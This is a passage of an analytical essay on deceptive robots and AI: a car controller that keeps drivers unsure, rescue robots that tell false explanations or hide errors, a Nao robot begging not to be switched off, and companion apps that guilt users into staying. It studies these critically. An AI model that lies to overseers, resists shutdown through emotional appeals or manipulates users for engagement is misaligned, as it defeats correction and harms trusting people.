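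Lack of consent can't be a decisive objection, because every car influences the cars around it. A human driver joining a busy highway edges forward until someone makes room, without asking the other drivers for permission. But edging forward usually makes the driver's intention clearer, while BAIT's influence cost rewards making the car's intention less clear. Some human drivers also bluff, but a manufacturer could install that tactic in thousands of cars.

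BAIT comes close to deception, although it makes no false statement and a driver who thinks the chances are even does not have a definite false belief. The 2022 version gained reward by keeping people unsure whether the robot wanted to avoid collisions, even though avoiding collisions was always part of its reward. Sagheb and colleagues write that such robots may "mislead" people. Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025) say in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* that critics could call this unpredictability "a form of strategic dishonesty". Driggs-Campbell also worked on BAIT.

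One way to judge the tactic is to ask whether it would still work if everyone knew about it. A staged failure would stop working, but deliberate unpredictability would still partly work, because a driver who knew that the car varied when it gave way could not tell what it would do in a given encounter. However, a driver who also knew about the safety limit could push ahead, confident that the car would back down before a crash. The tactic therefore depends on drivers not knowing, or not fully believing, that the car puts safety first, which is an odd thing for a manufacturer to want.

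BAIT's slow estimate carries over from one merge to the next, which is easy in an experiment with one driver. On a public road, the car would have to identify other people's vehicles and record how their drivers behave, or treat each stranger as an average driver and lose much of the benefit.

### Holding a place without hiding intentions

The best argument for BAIT is fairness, because a car that always gives way lets pushy drivers gain at the expense of its passengers and anyone stuck behind it. But the controller does not check who is being unfair. It tries to influence a driver when its merges fail or when the driver expects it to yield. In the experiments, the car was merging into the person's lane. Traffic rules generally require the driver changing lanes to give way, so a person who kept their speed was not necessarily exploiting anyone.

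Cooper and colleagues tried a method that does depend on who has the right of way. If a person forced the car off the bridge when it was the car's turn, the car honked. In the next round it crossed first and slowly, honking throughout, so the person could earn at most 2 cents of a possible 13. It then cooperated again if they did. Of the 31 people who bullied this car, 14 did so only once, compared with none of the 16 in the other group. Among those who drove with this car, 73% called their own driving fair, and about as many people as before called the car's driving fair. People could understand what the car was doing and avoid the penalty by following the rules. On a real road, however, a car that blocked a bridge for 18 seconds would also punish everyone waiting behind.

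Peng and colleagues propose a public rule for signalling. Their simulated car always nudges forward at an intersection when it is about to go, and sometimes does so when it is about to stop. The manufacturer announces these odds in advance. In their example, the driver initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the car will go, and the driver's trust in its signals is 0.6 out of 1. The car nudges forward about 22% of the time when it is about to stop. Drivers then wait until the way is clear in about 38% of encounters, compared with 20% if the car nudged forward only when it was about to go.

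This is more open than BAIT, but nearly half of the nudges come from a car that is about to stop. Announcing the odds makes the bluff honest only towards drivers who have heard the announcement, and most people do not learn the signalling policy of every car they meet. Peng and colleagues tested the rule only on simulated drivers. In their model, no signal can persuade the driver in the example if that driver's trust is below 0.25, so a car has a practical reason not to risk losing trust by bluffing.

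Unpredictability also affects people whom the controller does not model. A cyclist or a driver two cars back needs to know what the car will do as much as the driver it is meant to influence does. BAIT calculates the effect of unpredictability on only one driver, and Sagheb and colleagues say that how one robot influences several people is an open question. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that self-driving cars plan for an extra two metres when others might cut in, which would not affect anyone's beliefs. This would make short gaps safer but would not help a car that no one lets in.

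A car could instead be firm and predictable, taking its turn when it has the right of way and yielding when it doesn't. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* offers some indirect support. In its experiment, people cooperated with fair AI agents about as much as with other people, but less with agents that were selfish or always cooperative. The participants played games in which they exchanged messages, so the result may not carry over to a merge lasting a few seconds. Researchers could test this by adding a firm, predictable car to BAIT's user study. They should do so before anyone puts a deliberately unpredictable car on a public road, because a failed merge usually means only a short delay for a passenger, while a wrong guess by another driver could cause a crash.

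## A rescue robot that misleads its teammate for the team's benefit

Everyone in a rescue team wants to find survivors, whereas a self-driving car's passengers and the drivers around it may want different things. A rescue robot might find survivors sooner by misleading a human teammate. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked people whether that would be acceptable. The lies they described require only a small change to a method they had helped develop for giving honest explanations.

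### Explaining a plan by correcting a map

The method is called model reconciliation. A sensible plan can look foolish to someone with an outdated picture of the task. The robot compares its own picture with the one it thinks the person has. Its explanation is the smallest set of changes to the person's picture that would make its plan look like the best one.

Kambhampati gives the example of a robot searching a damaged building while its commander waits elsewhere. Both start with the same map, but the robot finds debris on the shortest path. It can clear the debris and go the way the commander expects, or it can take another route and tell the commander that the shortest path is blocked. Sending its whole updated map would also explain the detour, but the commander would have to read it all.

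Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot takes a 40-metre route. The commander's map shows three shorter routes, of 20, 25 and 30 metres, all through a door on the left. The door is open, but rubble beyond it blocks all three routes.

| What the robot tells the commander | Shortest route on the commander's map | Does the robot's route make sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 m | No |
| Rubble blocks the 20 m route | 25 m | No |
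| Rubble blocks the 20 m and 25 m routes | 30 m | No |
| Rubble blocks all three routes | 40 m | Yes |
| The left door is blocked (false) | 40 m | Yes |

The program first tries the map with no changes, then with single changes, then with pairs, and so on. It works out the best route on each version and stops when that route matches the robot's. If every change must be true, the shortest explanation has three parts, but a single false statement about the door would also make the robot's route look best.

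When Chakraborti, Kambhampati and two colleagues set out the method in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), they required that everything an explanation tells the listener be true. They noted that without this rule, a planner could give explanations that are false according to its own model. Removing the rule requires no other change to the program, because the program only checks whether the plan will make sense to the listener.

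Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that the truth may be easier to compute than a lie. The example has only eight possible sets of true changes, but if the robot could alter any of 20 features of the map, there would be over a million sets. Finding a lie can still be quick, since the robot in this example would need to check at most 20 single changes to find the one about the door. Sreedharan and colleagues also suggest that a robot could use a language model to invent new facts that fit the situation.

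Even in the honest version, the robot leaves out facts that don't affect its route. If rubble also blocks a fourth corridor, for example, the robot does not mention it, and the commander might send someone that way. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that one could call this a lie by omission, but they reserve "lie" for statements the robot knows to be false.

### Three ways to mislead a teammate

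In the 2018 study, 147 people recruited online imagined searching one floor of a building for victims after an earthquake. Forty-nine imagined misleading a human teammate, 48 imagined misleading a robot, and 50 judged a robot that misled a human. All rated three kinds of behaviour on a five-point scale.

In one case, the searcher falsely tells the teammate that an area is already clear, so that the teammate will search somewhere else. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this belief shaping, which means choosing an action or message for its effect on what someone believes. Belief shaping can also use true messages.

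Another scenario was the white lie about the door, told to a teammate puzzled by a roundabout route. In the remaining scenario, the searcher has no key to a door and says nothing. The searcher blocks the teammate's path so that the teammate has to unlock the door and the searcher can follow. The teammate takes a longer route without knowing why.

| Behaviour | Opinion at first | If the teammate would find out |
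|---|---|---|
| False report | Split, and similar in all three groups | Little change |
| White lie | Mostly favourable, with about 60% approving when the victim was a robot | No longer favourable, except towards a robot |
| Blocking the path | Mixed towards a human, about 60% approval towards a robot | Lower, but still highest towards a robot |

Most people were either for or against misleading a teammate, with few in between. They were more willing to mislead a robot than a human. When the teammate was human, their answers hardly depended on whether a person or a robot did the misleading, although they were somewhat more tolerant of blocking a path when a robot did it. The group that judged a robot misleading a human is most relevant to designers of rescue robots, and its opinions were about as divided as those of people who imagined misleading a human themselves.

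Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that the public seems positive towards lying for the greater good, at least in the abstract, but their study supports this only weakly. It was a thought experiment in which no participant was lied to. The questions also stated that the false information improved the team's performance or explained the plan more effectively, so participants did not have to consider whether it would. Each group had about 50 people, so two groups would have to differ by roughly 20 percentage points on a question before chance became an unlikely explanation. The question about the blocked path, as printed, asked whether it was fine "to provide this untrue information", although nobody provides any in that scenario.

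The drop in approval when the teammate would find out has two possible explanations. Participants may have felt that the lie was wrong and hoped to get away with it. Or they may have reasoned that discovery itself does harm, by making the teammate less willing to cooperate, in which case approving only of the secret lie was consistent.

### Whether a rescue team needs lies

The strongest argument for these lies is that rescuers have little time and poor radio links, and survivors may die while the team discusses its plans. People also lie to each other for good reasons. Wagner (2016), in *Lies and Deception*, writes that people lie for many reasons besides gain, and Sreedharan and colleagues note that many see white lies as helping to hold society together. A robot that never told white lies would follow a stricter standard than its teammates do.

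Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare the robot to a doctor, who may also know more than the person they are helping. An ancient text attributed to Hippocrates advises doctors to conceal most things from patients, and in the nineteenth century Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that patients should get only as much truth as is good for them. But doctors and patients now support such deception much less. In the 2004 British case *Chester v Afshar*, a court found against a surgeon who had not mentioned a 1–2% risk of paralysis, and the patient did not have to prove that she would have refused the operation. A patient also agrees to depend on a doctor temporarily, in the hope of getting well and becoming independent again. A rescue commander does not depend on the robot in this way and must keep making decisions for everyone else.

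The argument from lack of time is weaker than it looks, because each of the three scenarios has an honest alternative that is about as short. The robot could say "I'll search this area" instead of reporting that the area is clear. It could ask its teammate to open the door instead of blocking a path. It could say that there is no way through on the left instead of saying that the left door is blocked.

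The study included an explanation much like this last one. It truthfully stated that two parts of the building were not connected on one side, although the searcher had not chosen the route by reasoning that way. Only 15% of those with a human teammate objected, and more than half approved. Approval was about 10 percentage points higher when a robot gave the explanation, and about 20 points higher when a robot received it. The explanation leaves the commander with the correct map they need, although some would also call it a lie because it misrepresents how the robot chose its route.

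With the honest alternatives, the team may still need time to settle a disagreement. A teammate who hears "I'll search this area" can reply that they are closer. The false report prevents that reply, which is a large part of why a planner with high confidence in its own plan would choose it.

### When the robot is wrong

In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues return to the 2018 study and ask how anyone could guarantee that such a lie would benefit the team. The robot may have better sensors than its teammates, but a sensor can be faulty, the situation can change, and the robot can overlook something.

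A false report could cause the team to miss a survivor. Suppose the robot reports an area as clear because it intends to search it later. There is a 20% chance that a survivor is there, and a 10% chance that the robot breaks down before searching. The false report then creates a 2% chance that a survivor is left in an area the team believes is clear. To be worth that risk, sending the teammate elsewhere would have to raise the chance of saving someone by more than 2 percentage points.

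The commander might also use the lie about the door in other decisions, such as telling a second crew to avoid the door or to cut through a wall beside it. Model reconciliation does not account for this, because it tests a false statement only by its effect on how one plan looks. To be safe, the robot would have to predict every later decision that might depend on the lie, or correct the lie soon afterwards.

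A true explanation gives people a chance to correct the robot. Sreedharan and colleagues describe RADAR, a program that helps a commander plan how to fight fires. In one example, its plan included unexpected steps to alert a fire chief. When the commander asked why, RADAR explained that the chief had to know before either rescuers or large fire engines could go out. The commander agreed about the rescuers but said that the engines could go out without alerting the chief, and RADAR changed its plan. If RADAR had made up a more convincing reason, the commander could not have found the error.

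A false explanation may also be harder to resist than a true one. In *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Their experiment did not involve robots or teammates with expertise of their own. But a robot that chooses its explanation to fit what the listener already believes has the same advantage, because the explanation does not also have to fit the facts.

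The same technique could hide the robot's own mistakes. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021), a survey, gives the example of a robot that breaks a cup, buys a new one and explains that the old cup was dirty. A rescue robot that brought down a ceiling could similarly explain its detour by reporting that it had found the corridor blocked. A program that judges explanations only by whether they make the robot's actions look sensible cannot distinguish this excuse from a helpful simplification.

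Requiring every statement to be true would rule out the false report, the white lie and the excuse about the cup. It would still allow the robot to block its teammate's path, because doing so involves no false statement. The teammate knows the path is blocked, but not who blocked it or why. To prevent this, designers would also need a rule about actions, such as requiring the robot to announce any obstacle it creates.

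### Whether people think a robot can lie

A robot that gives false information might seem to be malfunctioning rather than lying. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) recruited 399 people in the United States and analysed the answers of 333. They read about Ken, a hotel receptionist, who is either an experienced employee or an advanced robot. A guest asks for the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, so he says she is not in the hotel. In half of the stories the manager has just gone out, so Ken's statement is accidentally true.

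| Share who said that Ken lied | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Statement false | 92% | 92% |
| Statement accidentally true | 75% | 64% |

The difference in the bottom row is not statistically significant, and people blamed the robot as much as the human. But when the statement was accidentally true, Kneer's figures imply that about 97% thought the human had intended to deceive the guest, and about 78% thought the robot had.

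These answers show how people use the word "lie", not whether a robot has intentions in any deeper sense. People may also have answered this way because the story describes what the robot "knows" and "thinks". A commander who finds the left door open would have no such description and might suspect a broken sensor.

Kneer worries that people who blame a robot will put less blame on the humans who used it, as they did in other experiments he cites. For a rescue robot, those humans would include whoever removed the rule that explanations must be true. Chakraborti writes that he developed the algorithms behind all of the scenarios in the 2018 study with good intentions, and that he would be remiss not to consider their other uses.

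### Apologising for a lie

In *Lying About Lying* (2023), Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard tested what a robot can say after a lie comes out. They had 341 people online and 20 in a laboratory play a driving game in which they were rushing a dying friend to hospital. A robotic assistant told them that it had detected police ahead and advised them to stay under 20 miles per hour. On arrival they learned that there had been no police. The assistant then gave one of five replies:

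| Reply | Admits the lie? |
|---|---|
| A plain apology for deceiving the driver | Yes |
| An emotional apology that asks for forgiveness | Yes |
| An apology explaining that it feared the driver would be reckless | Yes |
| "I am sorry" | No |
| A statement that they have arrived | No |

The lie affected how people drove, since 45% of those in the laboratory did not speed, and many of them said they had assumed the robot knew more than they did. None of the replies fully restored trust. The most effective was "I am sorry", which did not mention the deception. Among the replies that admitted the lie, the explanation worked best.

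The researchers think the bare apology worked because people assume that false information from a machine is an error. This explanation fits Kneer's results if people recognise a robot's lie when they know what the robot thought, but don't suspect one otherwise. It also means the most effective way to repair trust was a second deception, because it left drivers with the wrong idea of what had happened. A planner rewarded for regaining trust would choose the bare apology, just as a planner for the hospital delivery robot would often choose to deny a failure.

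For a rescue team, the explanation is the better reply even if it restores less trust. A commander who knows that the robot lies when it expects resistance can check its reports. If the commander blames a faulty sensor instead, they might send the robot for repair and then believe its next lie.

Sreedharan and colleagues suspect that people would be much more critical of a robot that lied to them than of one that made an honest mistake. The scouting game described earlier gives this some support, since trust recovered after a partner's error but fell further after a deliberate choice. But according to the University of Michigan, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert found that after a robot's third mistake, none of the repair strategies they tried, including apologies and explanations, fully restored its trustworthiness. A robot that lied whenever lying saved time could reach that point during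 a single search.

### Asking permission in advance

A team could agree before a mission that the robot may mislead its members when lives are at stake, which would answer the objection that they never consented. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* proposes a test based on whether the speaker has invited the listener's trust. By this test, bluffing over a price may be permissible, depending on the culture. But a robot that reports which rooms are clear invites its teammates to rely on the report, so by the same test it should not lie unless they have agreed to it.

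But permitting a robot to deceive its team can reduce their trust even if it never does so. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) describes an experiment with displays on vehicles that signal to other road users. Participants who had been told that the display might deceive them trusted it significantly less, whether or not it did. In the researchers' model, well-meant deception could help under certain conditions, but they warn that the loss of trust could make later encounters less efficient. A rescue team that had agreed to be misled would have to question even the robot's true reports, and might search some rooms twice to check.

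People can enjoy a deception and still trust the robot less for it. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), a robot teased people while handing them an object, like the street vendors who pull an ice cream cone away as the customer reaches for it. People enjoyed this more than a normal handover and rated the robot as slightly more competent, but also as less reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent, and they felt less safe. These results suggest that deception can reduce trust even when the robot means well, though they may not apply to a rescue because the stakes were trivial.

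In *RoboLeaks*, Esposito, Rossi and colleagues propose a compromise in which a robot tells well-meant lies but gives itself away through signs of nervousness that look accidental. They mention rescuers who keep victims calm by playing down their injuries, and they plan to begin with a low-risk game for students. The robot would be faking the nervousness too, and the signs would probably not make its lies more transparent. People's own signs of lying are unreliable, and a teammate who missed the robot's signs would be no better informed. A teammate who noticed them would not believe the lie, so the robot might as well have told the truth.

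There may still be emergencies in which a lie would save someone and no honest message would. People disagree about whether a human rescuer should lie then, and Gillham (2024), in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, reports that many accept a robot's lie about the outside world if it spares someone pain. But a general ability to lie would affect every report the robot makes. Rogers (2024), in *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?*, adds that robots designed to learn social skills from people may learn to lie without being programmed to, so designers who want honest reports may have to test for lying. When the problem is just a long explanation and a poor radio link, the robot can say that the left side is impassable and send the details later.

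## Companion robots that appear to have feelings

A companion robot can give people false beliefs about itself, for example that it is fond of them, is in pain or understands what they tell it. Nobody can check these beliefs by looking, whereas a rescue robot's teammate can find out whether it lied about a blocked door by trying to open the door. Companies that make companion robots also have reasons to encourage these beliefs, since people may spend more time with a machine that seems to care.

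### A robot that begged to stay on

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, tested how people respond when a robot seems afraid. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room chose Nao's scripted replies, though participants thought they were testing a new algorithm. Nao joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the task with the others.

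A voice on a loudspeaker then told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao cried "Please do not switch me off!" to 43 of them and said it was scared that it would stay dark.

| | Nao begged | Nao stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Left it on | 13 of 43 | 1 of 42 |
| Average delay before switching off a chatty Nao | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Average delay before switching off a task-focused Nao | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

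The earlier conversation did not significantly affect whether people left Nao on. But people hesitated longest when a robot that had shown no feelings suddenly begged, perhaps because they had to make sense of the change.

Of the 14 people who left Nao on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they did not want to act against its will. Others were curious or afraid of doing something wrong. These answers suggest that some people believed Nao was frightened, though people also talk this way about characters in films. Horstmann and colleagues do not report whether participants thought Nao could feel fear. Participants also lost nothing by leaving it on, so the experiment can't show how much they would have given up for it. But the experiment may have understated the plea's effect, because many participants took the announcement as a request to switch Nao off.

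### Lies, hidden cameras and sore muscles

In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher divides robot deception into three types. External state deception is about the world, such as the rescue robot's false report. In superficial state deception, a robot signals that it has an ability or inner state it lacks. In hidden state deception, it uses a signal to conceal an ability or inner state it has.

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), Rosero, Dula and colleagues asked 498 people to judge these types of deception. Each person read one of three stories and rated the robot's behaviour.

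| Story | Approval (−100 to 100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A care robot tells Maria, who has Alzheimer's, that her dead husband will be home soon | 22.7 | 62.4 | 55% |
| A cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films a guest | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% |
| A shop robot helping to carry a couch says it will be sore tomorrow | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% |

People found the lie to Maria and the feigned soreness about equally deceptive, but their approval differed by 62 points. They seem to have cared more about the purpose of the deception. Most of those who justified the lie to Maria said it prevented harm or spared her feelings. The shop robot's complaint of soreness led a worried colleague to send it away and ask another person to carry the couch.

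Each type of deception had only one story, so the ratings don't show whether people were judging the type itself or its purpose and consequences. People might have approved of a robot that feigned soreness to stop someone from lifting too much. Secret filming also invades privacy whether the camera is in a robot or a smoke alarm. The cleaning robot never signalled that it was not filming, so its filming does not clearly fit Danaher's definition of hidden state deception.

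The stories also differed in whom people blamed. In the filming story, 111 of 161 people said the property's owner or manager was also deceptive. In each of the other two stories, about three-quarters named only the robot. Only 21 of the 166 people who read about the sore robot mentioned its programmer or creator, although the robot has no muscles and someone must have designed it to complain of soreness.

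### Whether a show of feeling deceives

Amanda and Noel Sharkey argue that deception does not require intention. They focus on whoever ends up with the false belief. A harmless butterfly whose markings resemble those of an inedible species deceives birds without intending to. Some people with dementia believe that a therapy doll is a real baby, although its makers only meant to produce a toy. Similarly, the Sharkeys say, a robot deceives anyone who believes that it loves them, because today's robots have no feelings.

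They do not think all such deception is wrong. A robotic seal can calm an anxious patient, for example. They think deception is wrong when it harms people or society, whatever its designers intended. A child might, for instance, come to prefer a robot that always agrees with them to friends who sometimes don't.

Danaher thinks that robots usually do not deceive people by appearing to have feelings. We cannot observe anyone else's feelings directly. He knows he loves his partner because he feels it, but she can judge only by what he says and does. He argues that we should judge robots by the same kind of evidence, a position he calls ethical behaviourism. This position concerns what we are justified in believing and leaves open what feelings ultimately are. The evidence must be complete and consistent. Painted eyes do not show that a robot can see, but following someone around a room and describing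 their clothes would be better evidence. A robot that acts affectionately while working against its user's interests does not behave consistently.

Danaher considers hiding an ability much worse. His main example is a robot that turns its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as a sale, and thick ones, such as friendship, which involve duties of loyalty. If a robot has become someone's friend, spying on them is a betrayal. He adds that people who consider all such friendships fake cannot easily explain this special harm. But a con artist who only pretends to be a friend also betrays the victim, so the Sharkeys can condemn the spying robot as strongly as Danaher does.

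In *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception*, Musiał (2023) objects that behaviour alone can't show whether a feeling is genuine, because the same behaviour can have different explanations. Danaher has partly accepted this point in a related debate about robots' moral status. He now allows arguments from the best explanation of a robot's behaviour, but still thinks behaviour is enough evidence.

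Musiał's objection is convincing for a robot like Nao. The researchers wrote Nao's plea and one of them triggered it, which fully explains the plea without assuming that Nao felt fear. We rarely have such an explanation for another person's behaviour, so it makes sense to rely more on outward signs with people. The task-focused Nao might also fail Danaher's test of consistency, since it had shown no emotion before, but a robot with a longer script could pass that test for years. A robot that uses a language model is harder to judge because nobody wrote its exact words, although it may talk about fear only because people do in the text it learned from.

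*Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (Sætra, 2021) rejects Danaher's division for a different reason. A robot that feigns empathy hides its lack of empathy, and one that pretends to ponder a question hides how fast it can answer. Danaher could reply that lacking a feeling is not a hidden ability, and that hidden abilities are more dangerous. Someone who doesn't know about a robot's camera won't be careful enough around it, whereas mistaking painted eyes for working ones only makes people too careful. This reply works for eyes but not for affection, because someone who wrongly believes a robot cares about them may tell it secrets or follow its advice.

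Sætra focuses mainly on what he calls partial deception, where people know that a robot is a machine but can't help responding as if it were alive. He warns that robots could damage a culture in which people trust one another by default. People who learn that a robot misled them may become less trusting, including of other people. Over a longer period, a society full of machines that exploit friendliness might favour people who respond less to social signals.

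The evidence for this is thin, and Sætra calls for more research. People lost some trust in the teasing ice cream robot, but they rated only that robot, not other people. The faster process also requires people to discover that a robot has misled them. Someone who always knew that Nao was a machine has less to discover, so partial deception would have to cause damage mainly through the slower process, which is much harder to test.

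Danaher's definition requires a deceptive signal to serve some further end, which may belong to the robot's maker, but nobody has to plan the deception consciously. Sætra does not require intention either. The writers disagree more about a robot that comforts a lonely person, conceals no abilities and sells nothing. Danaher thinks it could be a genuine friend. The Sharkeys think it deceives the person, but would judge it by its effects on that person's life. Sætra would also ask what happens to trust between people if such robots become common, even if this person is content.

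### Why an explanation may not be enough

Telling people how a robot works is one remedy for false beliefs about its feelings, but Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that it does not secure informed consent. They take their standard for consent from medicine and research, where a person must receive and understand the relevant information and be free to decide.

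They think social robots interfere with people's understanding and freedom. A robot's appearance is a poor guide to its abilities, since a robot can close its eyes and keep watching through another camera. People also respond to faces and lifelike movement automatically, and even infants follow a robot's gaze. Someone who knows that a robot feels nothing may therefore still find it hard to refuse. Berzuk and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot urged people to continue a dull task. Nearly half obeyed, although the researchers had told them they could stop at any time.

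The experiment with Nao gives this argument some support. Participants who were enthusiastic about technology waited longer to switch Nao off when it begged than when it was silent, while those with little enthusiasm took about as long either way. We would expect the reverse if familiarity with machines protected people. But people can be enthusiastic about technology without knowing much about it, the two groups did not differ significantly in how strongly the plea affected them (p = 0.077), and the enthusiasts may just have wanted to see what Nao would do next. The researchers also did not tell participants beforehand that the plea was scripted. In a better test, they would tell half of the participants and compare how many in each half left Nao on.

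*Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a related experiment in which disclosure failed. Over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, and labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, although most people believed the label. However, an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, so the label gave readers little reason to discount the messages. A robot's plea for mercy is different, because it gives people a reason to act only if the robot is actually afraid.

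Berzuk and colleagues are right that knowledge doesn't stop people from responding socially to robots, but these responses don't always prevent consent. People cry over film characters they know are invented, and we still think they agreed to watch. Of the 43 people who heard the robot Nao beg to be left on, 30 tried to switch it off anyway. Consent is more at risk when a machine uses the social response to ask for something, especially while the person is deciding whether to stop.

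Berzuk and colleagues recommend that designers disclose as much as possible and try to limit any illusion to matters that hardly affect the user's decision to interact. By that standard, Nao could joke about pizza but should not beg to stay on when someone tries to turn it off.

### Companions that ask people to stay

Some companion apps, which people use to chat with artificial friends or partners, already make emotional appeals when users try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps by having a language model play a user who said goodbye after four exchanges. The companions responded to 37% of 1,200 farewells with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. One example is "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave."

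An app needs only a very simple model of the user to time these appeals. De Freitas and colleagues identified farewells by searching real conversations for 60 common phrases, such as "gtg" for "got to go". Farewells appeared in only 12% to 23% of conversations in their three datasets, but in more than half of the longest ones. An appeal triggered by a goodbye would therefore disproportionately reach the people who use a companion most.

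In experiments with 3,300 US adults, manipulative replies to a user's goodbye increased engagement afterwards by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or angry, not because they were enjoying themselves. The replies also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive. A company that measured only time spent in the app could mistake angry exchanges for success.

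Some of these tactics can work even on people who don't believe the companion has feelings. They may still be curious about what it was about to say, for example. Correcting the belief that it has feelings would weaken appeals to guilt more than appeals to curiosity.

There may be limits to how much a companion can change a person's mind over time. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found much less influence when the persuasion was covert. Its 3,160 participants used a general-purpose chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began, so they were familiar with it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive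 conversation.

| | Covert, over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site, 40% of its users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If we assume that the chatbot had no effect on those users, it shifted the others' attitudes by about 0.06 standard deviations, only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The topic typically came up only a few times for these users, and the chatbot raised it only in passing. When the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to favour it, attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations. Covert persuasion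 can therefore work when the conversation is about the relevant topic.

A household robot would also have few openings to change people's politics, if its maker wanted that. But if its maker wanted people to stay with the robot, it would have openings every day, when they went to bed or left the house. It could detect someone picking up their coat and appeal to them to stay before they said goodbye. Its body might also make the appeal harder to resist. Berzuk and colleagues cite studies in which people complied more with physical robots than with characters on a screen, and felt more sympathy for a robot in distress.

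But we can't estimate a robot's influence just by scaling up the figures for apps. De Freitas and colleagues tested text conversations, and Nao begged each person only once. People might get used to a robot that begged every night, or decide to return it. Researchers could find out by placing robots in homes for several weeks and measuring how often people changed their plans, how they felt about it and whether they kept the robot.

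### When correcting the belief does harm

People can suffer when a companion changes, even if they know it is software. In 2023, Replika, a companion app, stopped holding erotic conversations with its users. Berzuk and colleagues report that the company felt it had to post suicide prevention information, and later restored the feature for existing users. A designer who wants to correct a belief that a companion has encouraged for years should therefore consider correcting it gradually.

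Correcting a person with dementia may not leave them better informed. If the robot tells Maria that her husband is dead, she may grieve, forget and ask again the next day. Saying that he will be home soon avoids this, but it could leave her waiting anxiously at the door. The robot could instead say that she seems to be missing him and ask how they met, an honest alternative that Rosero and colleagues' story does not mention. Under Chisholm and Feehan's broad definition, letting her go on believing that he is alive would still be deception, but the robot would not have told her anything false. If she went out at night to look for him, the robot should call a carer instead of arguing with her.

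The same reasoning applies to beliefs about the robot itself. Repeatedly telling a calm patient that a robotic seal is not alive achieves little, but a carer may need to step in if the patient goes hungry to feed it or worries that it is ill. Someone should also check that the robot is there for the patient's benefit, because a quiet patient is convenient for a busy care home. The Sharkeys warn that relatives may visit less often if they think a robot meets the person's need for company. That belief would be false, and correcting it would not cause the repeated distress that correcting the patient might.

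Unlike Maria, children can usually remember a correction and build on it. They may be disappointed to learn that a robot does not love them, but the knowledge will help them with other machines too. Berzuk and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a boy with autism spent about 15 minutes with a Nao robot and made more eye contact with it than with his teacher. This is a possible benefit, although a single session can't show that the effect would last or extend to people. The researchers who ran the session mentioned the risk of permanent attachment.

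A parent can accept the terms for a companion robot, but the child may not understand that it can record what they say. Berzuk and colleagues cite evidence that children tell robots secrets they would not tell an adult. If a robot passes these secrets on, telling the child that it has no feelings does little to protect them. The child needs to know, before confiding in it, that a parent or a company may be listening.

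## Laws and design principles for acting on inferred mental states

A company whose robot hears a child's secrets or detects that an adult is lonely can use that information to help them or to sell them something. Lawmakers have mostly written rules for AI in general or for chatbots, but many of these also apply to robots.

The European Union's AI Act bans, among other practices, manipulation, exploiting the vulnerabilities of certain groups, and inferring emotions at work or in education. These bans have applied since February 2025. A company that breaks one can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explains how the Commission interprets each ban. The guidelines are not binding, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes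 the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### A robot that sells company to lonely people

Suppose a home robot estimates how lonely its owner is from their tone of voice and how often they have visitors. When the estimate passes 80%, the robot tells them it missed them all day and could keep them company every evening for a €30 monthly subscription.

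To stop this under the ban on manipulation, a regulator would have to show four things:

- A company sold, supplied or used an AI system.
- The system used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique distorted people's behaviour, or aimed to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decided something they otherwise would not have.
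- The decision caused significant harm to them or to someone else, or was reasonably likely to.

The robot's technique probably qualifies. Its claim to have missed its owner was deceptive because it had not. The timing also resembles one of the Commission's examples of manipulation, in which a system secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. If the robot had only stated the price and described the plan, that would have been lawful persuasion.

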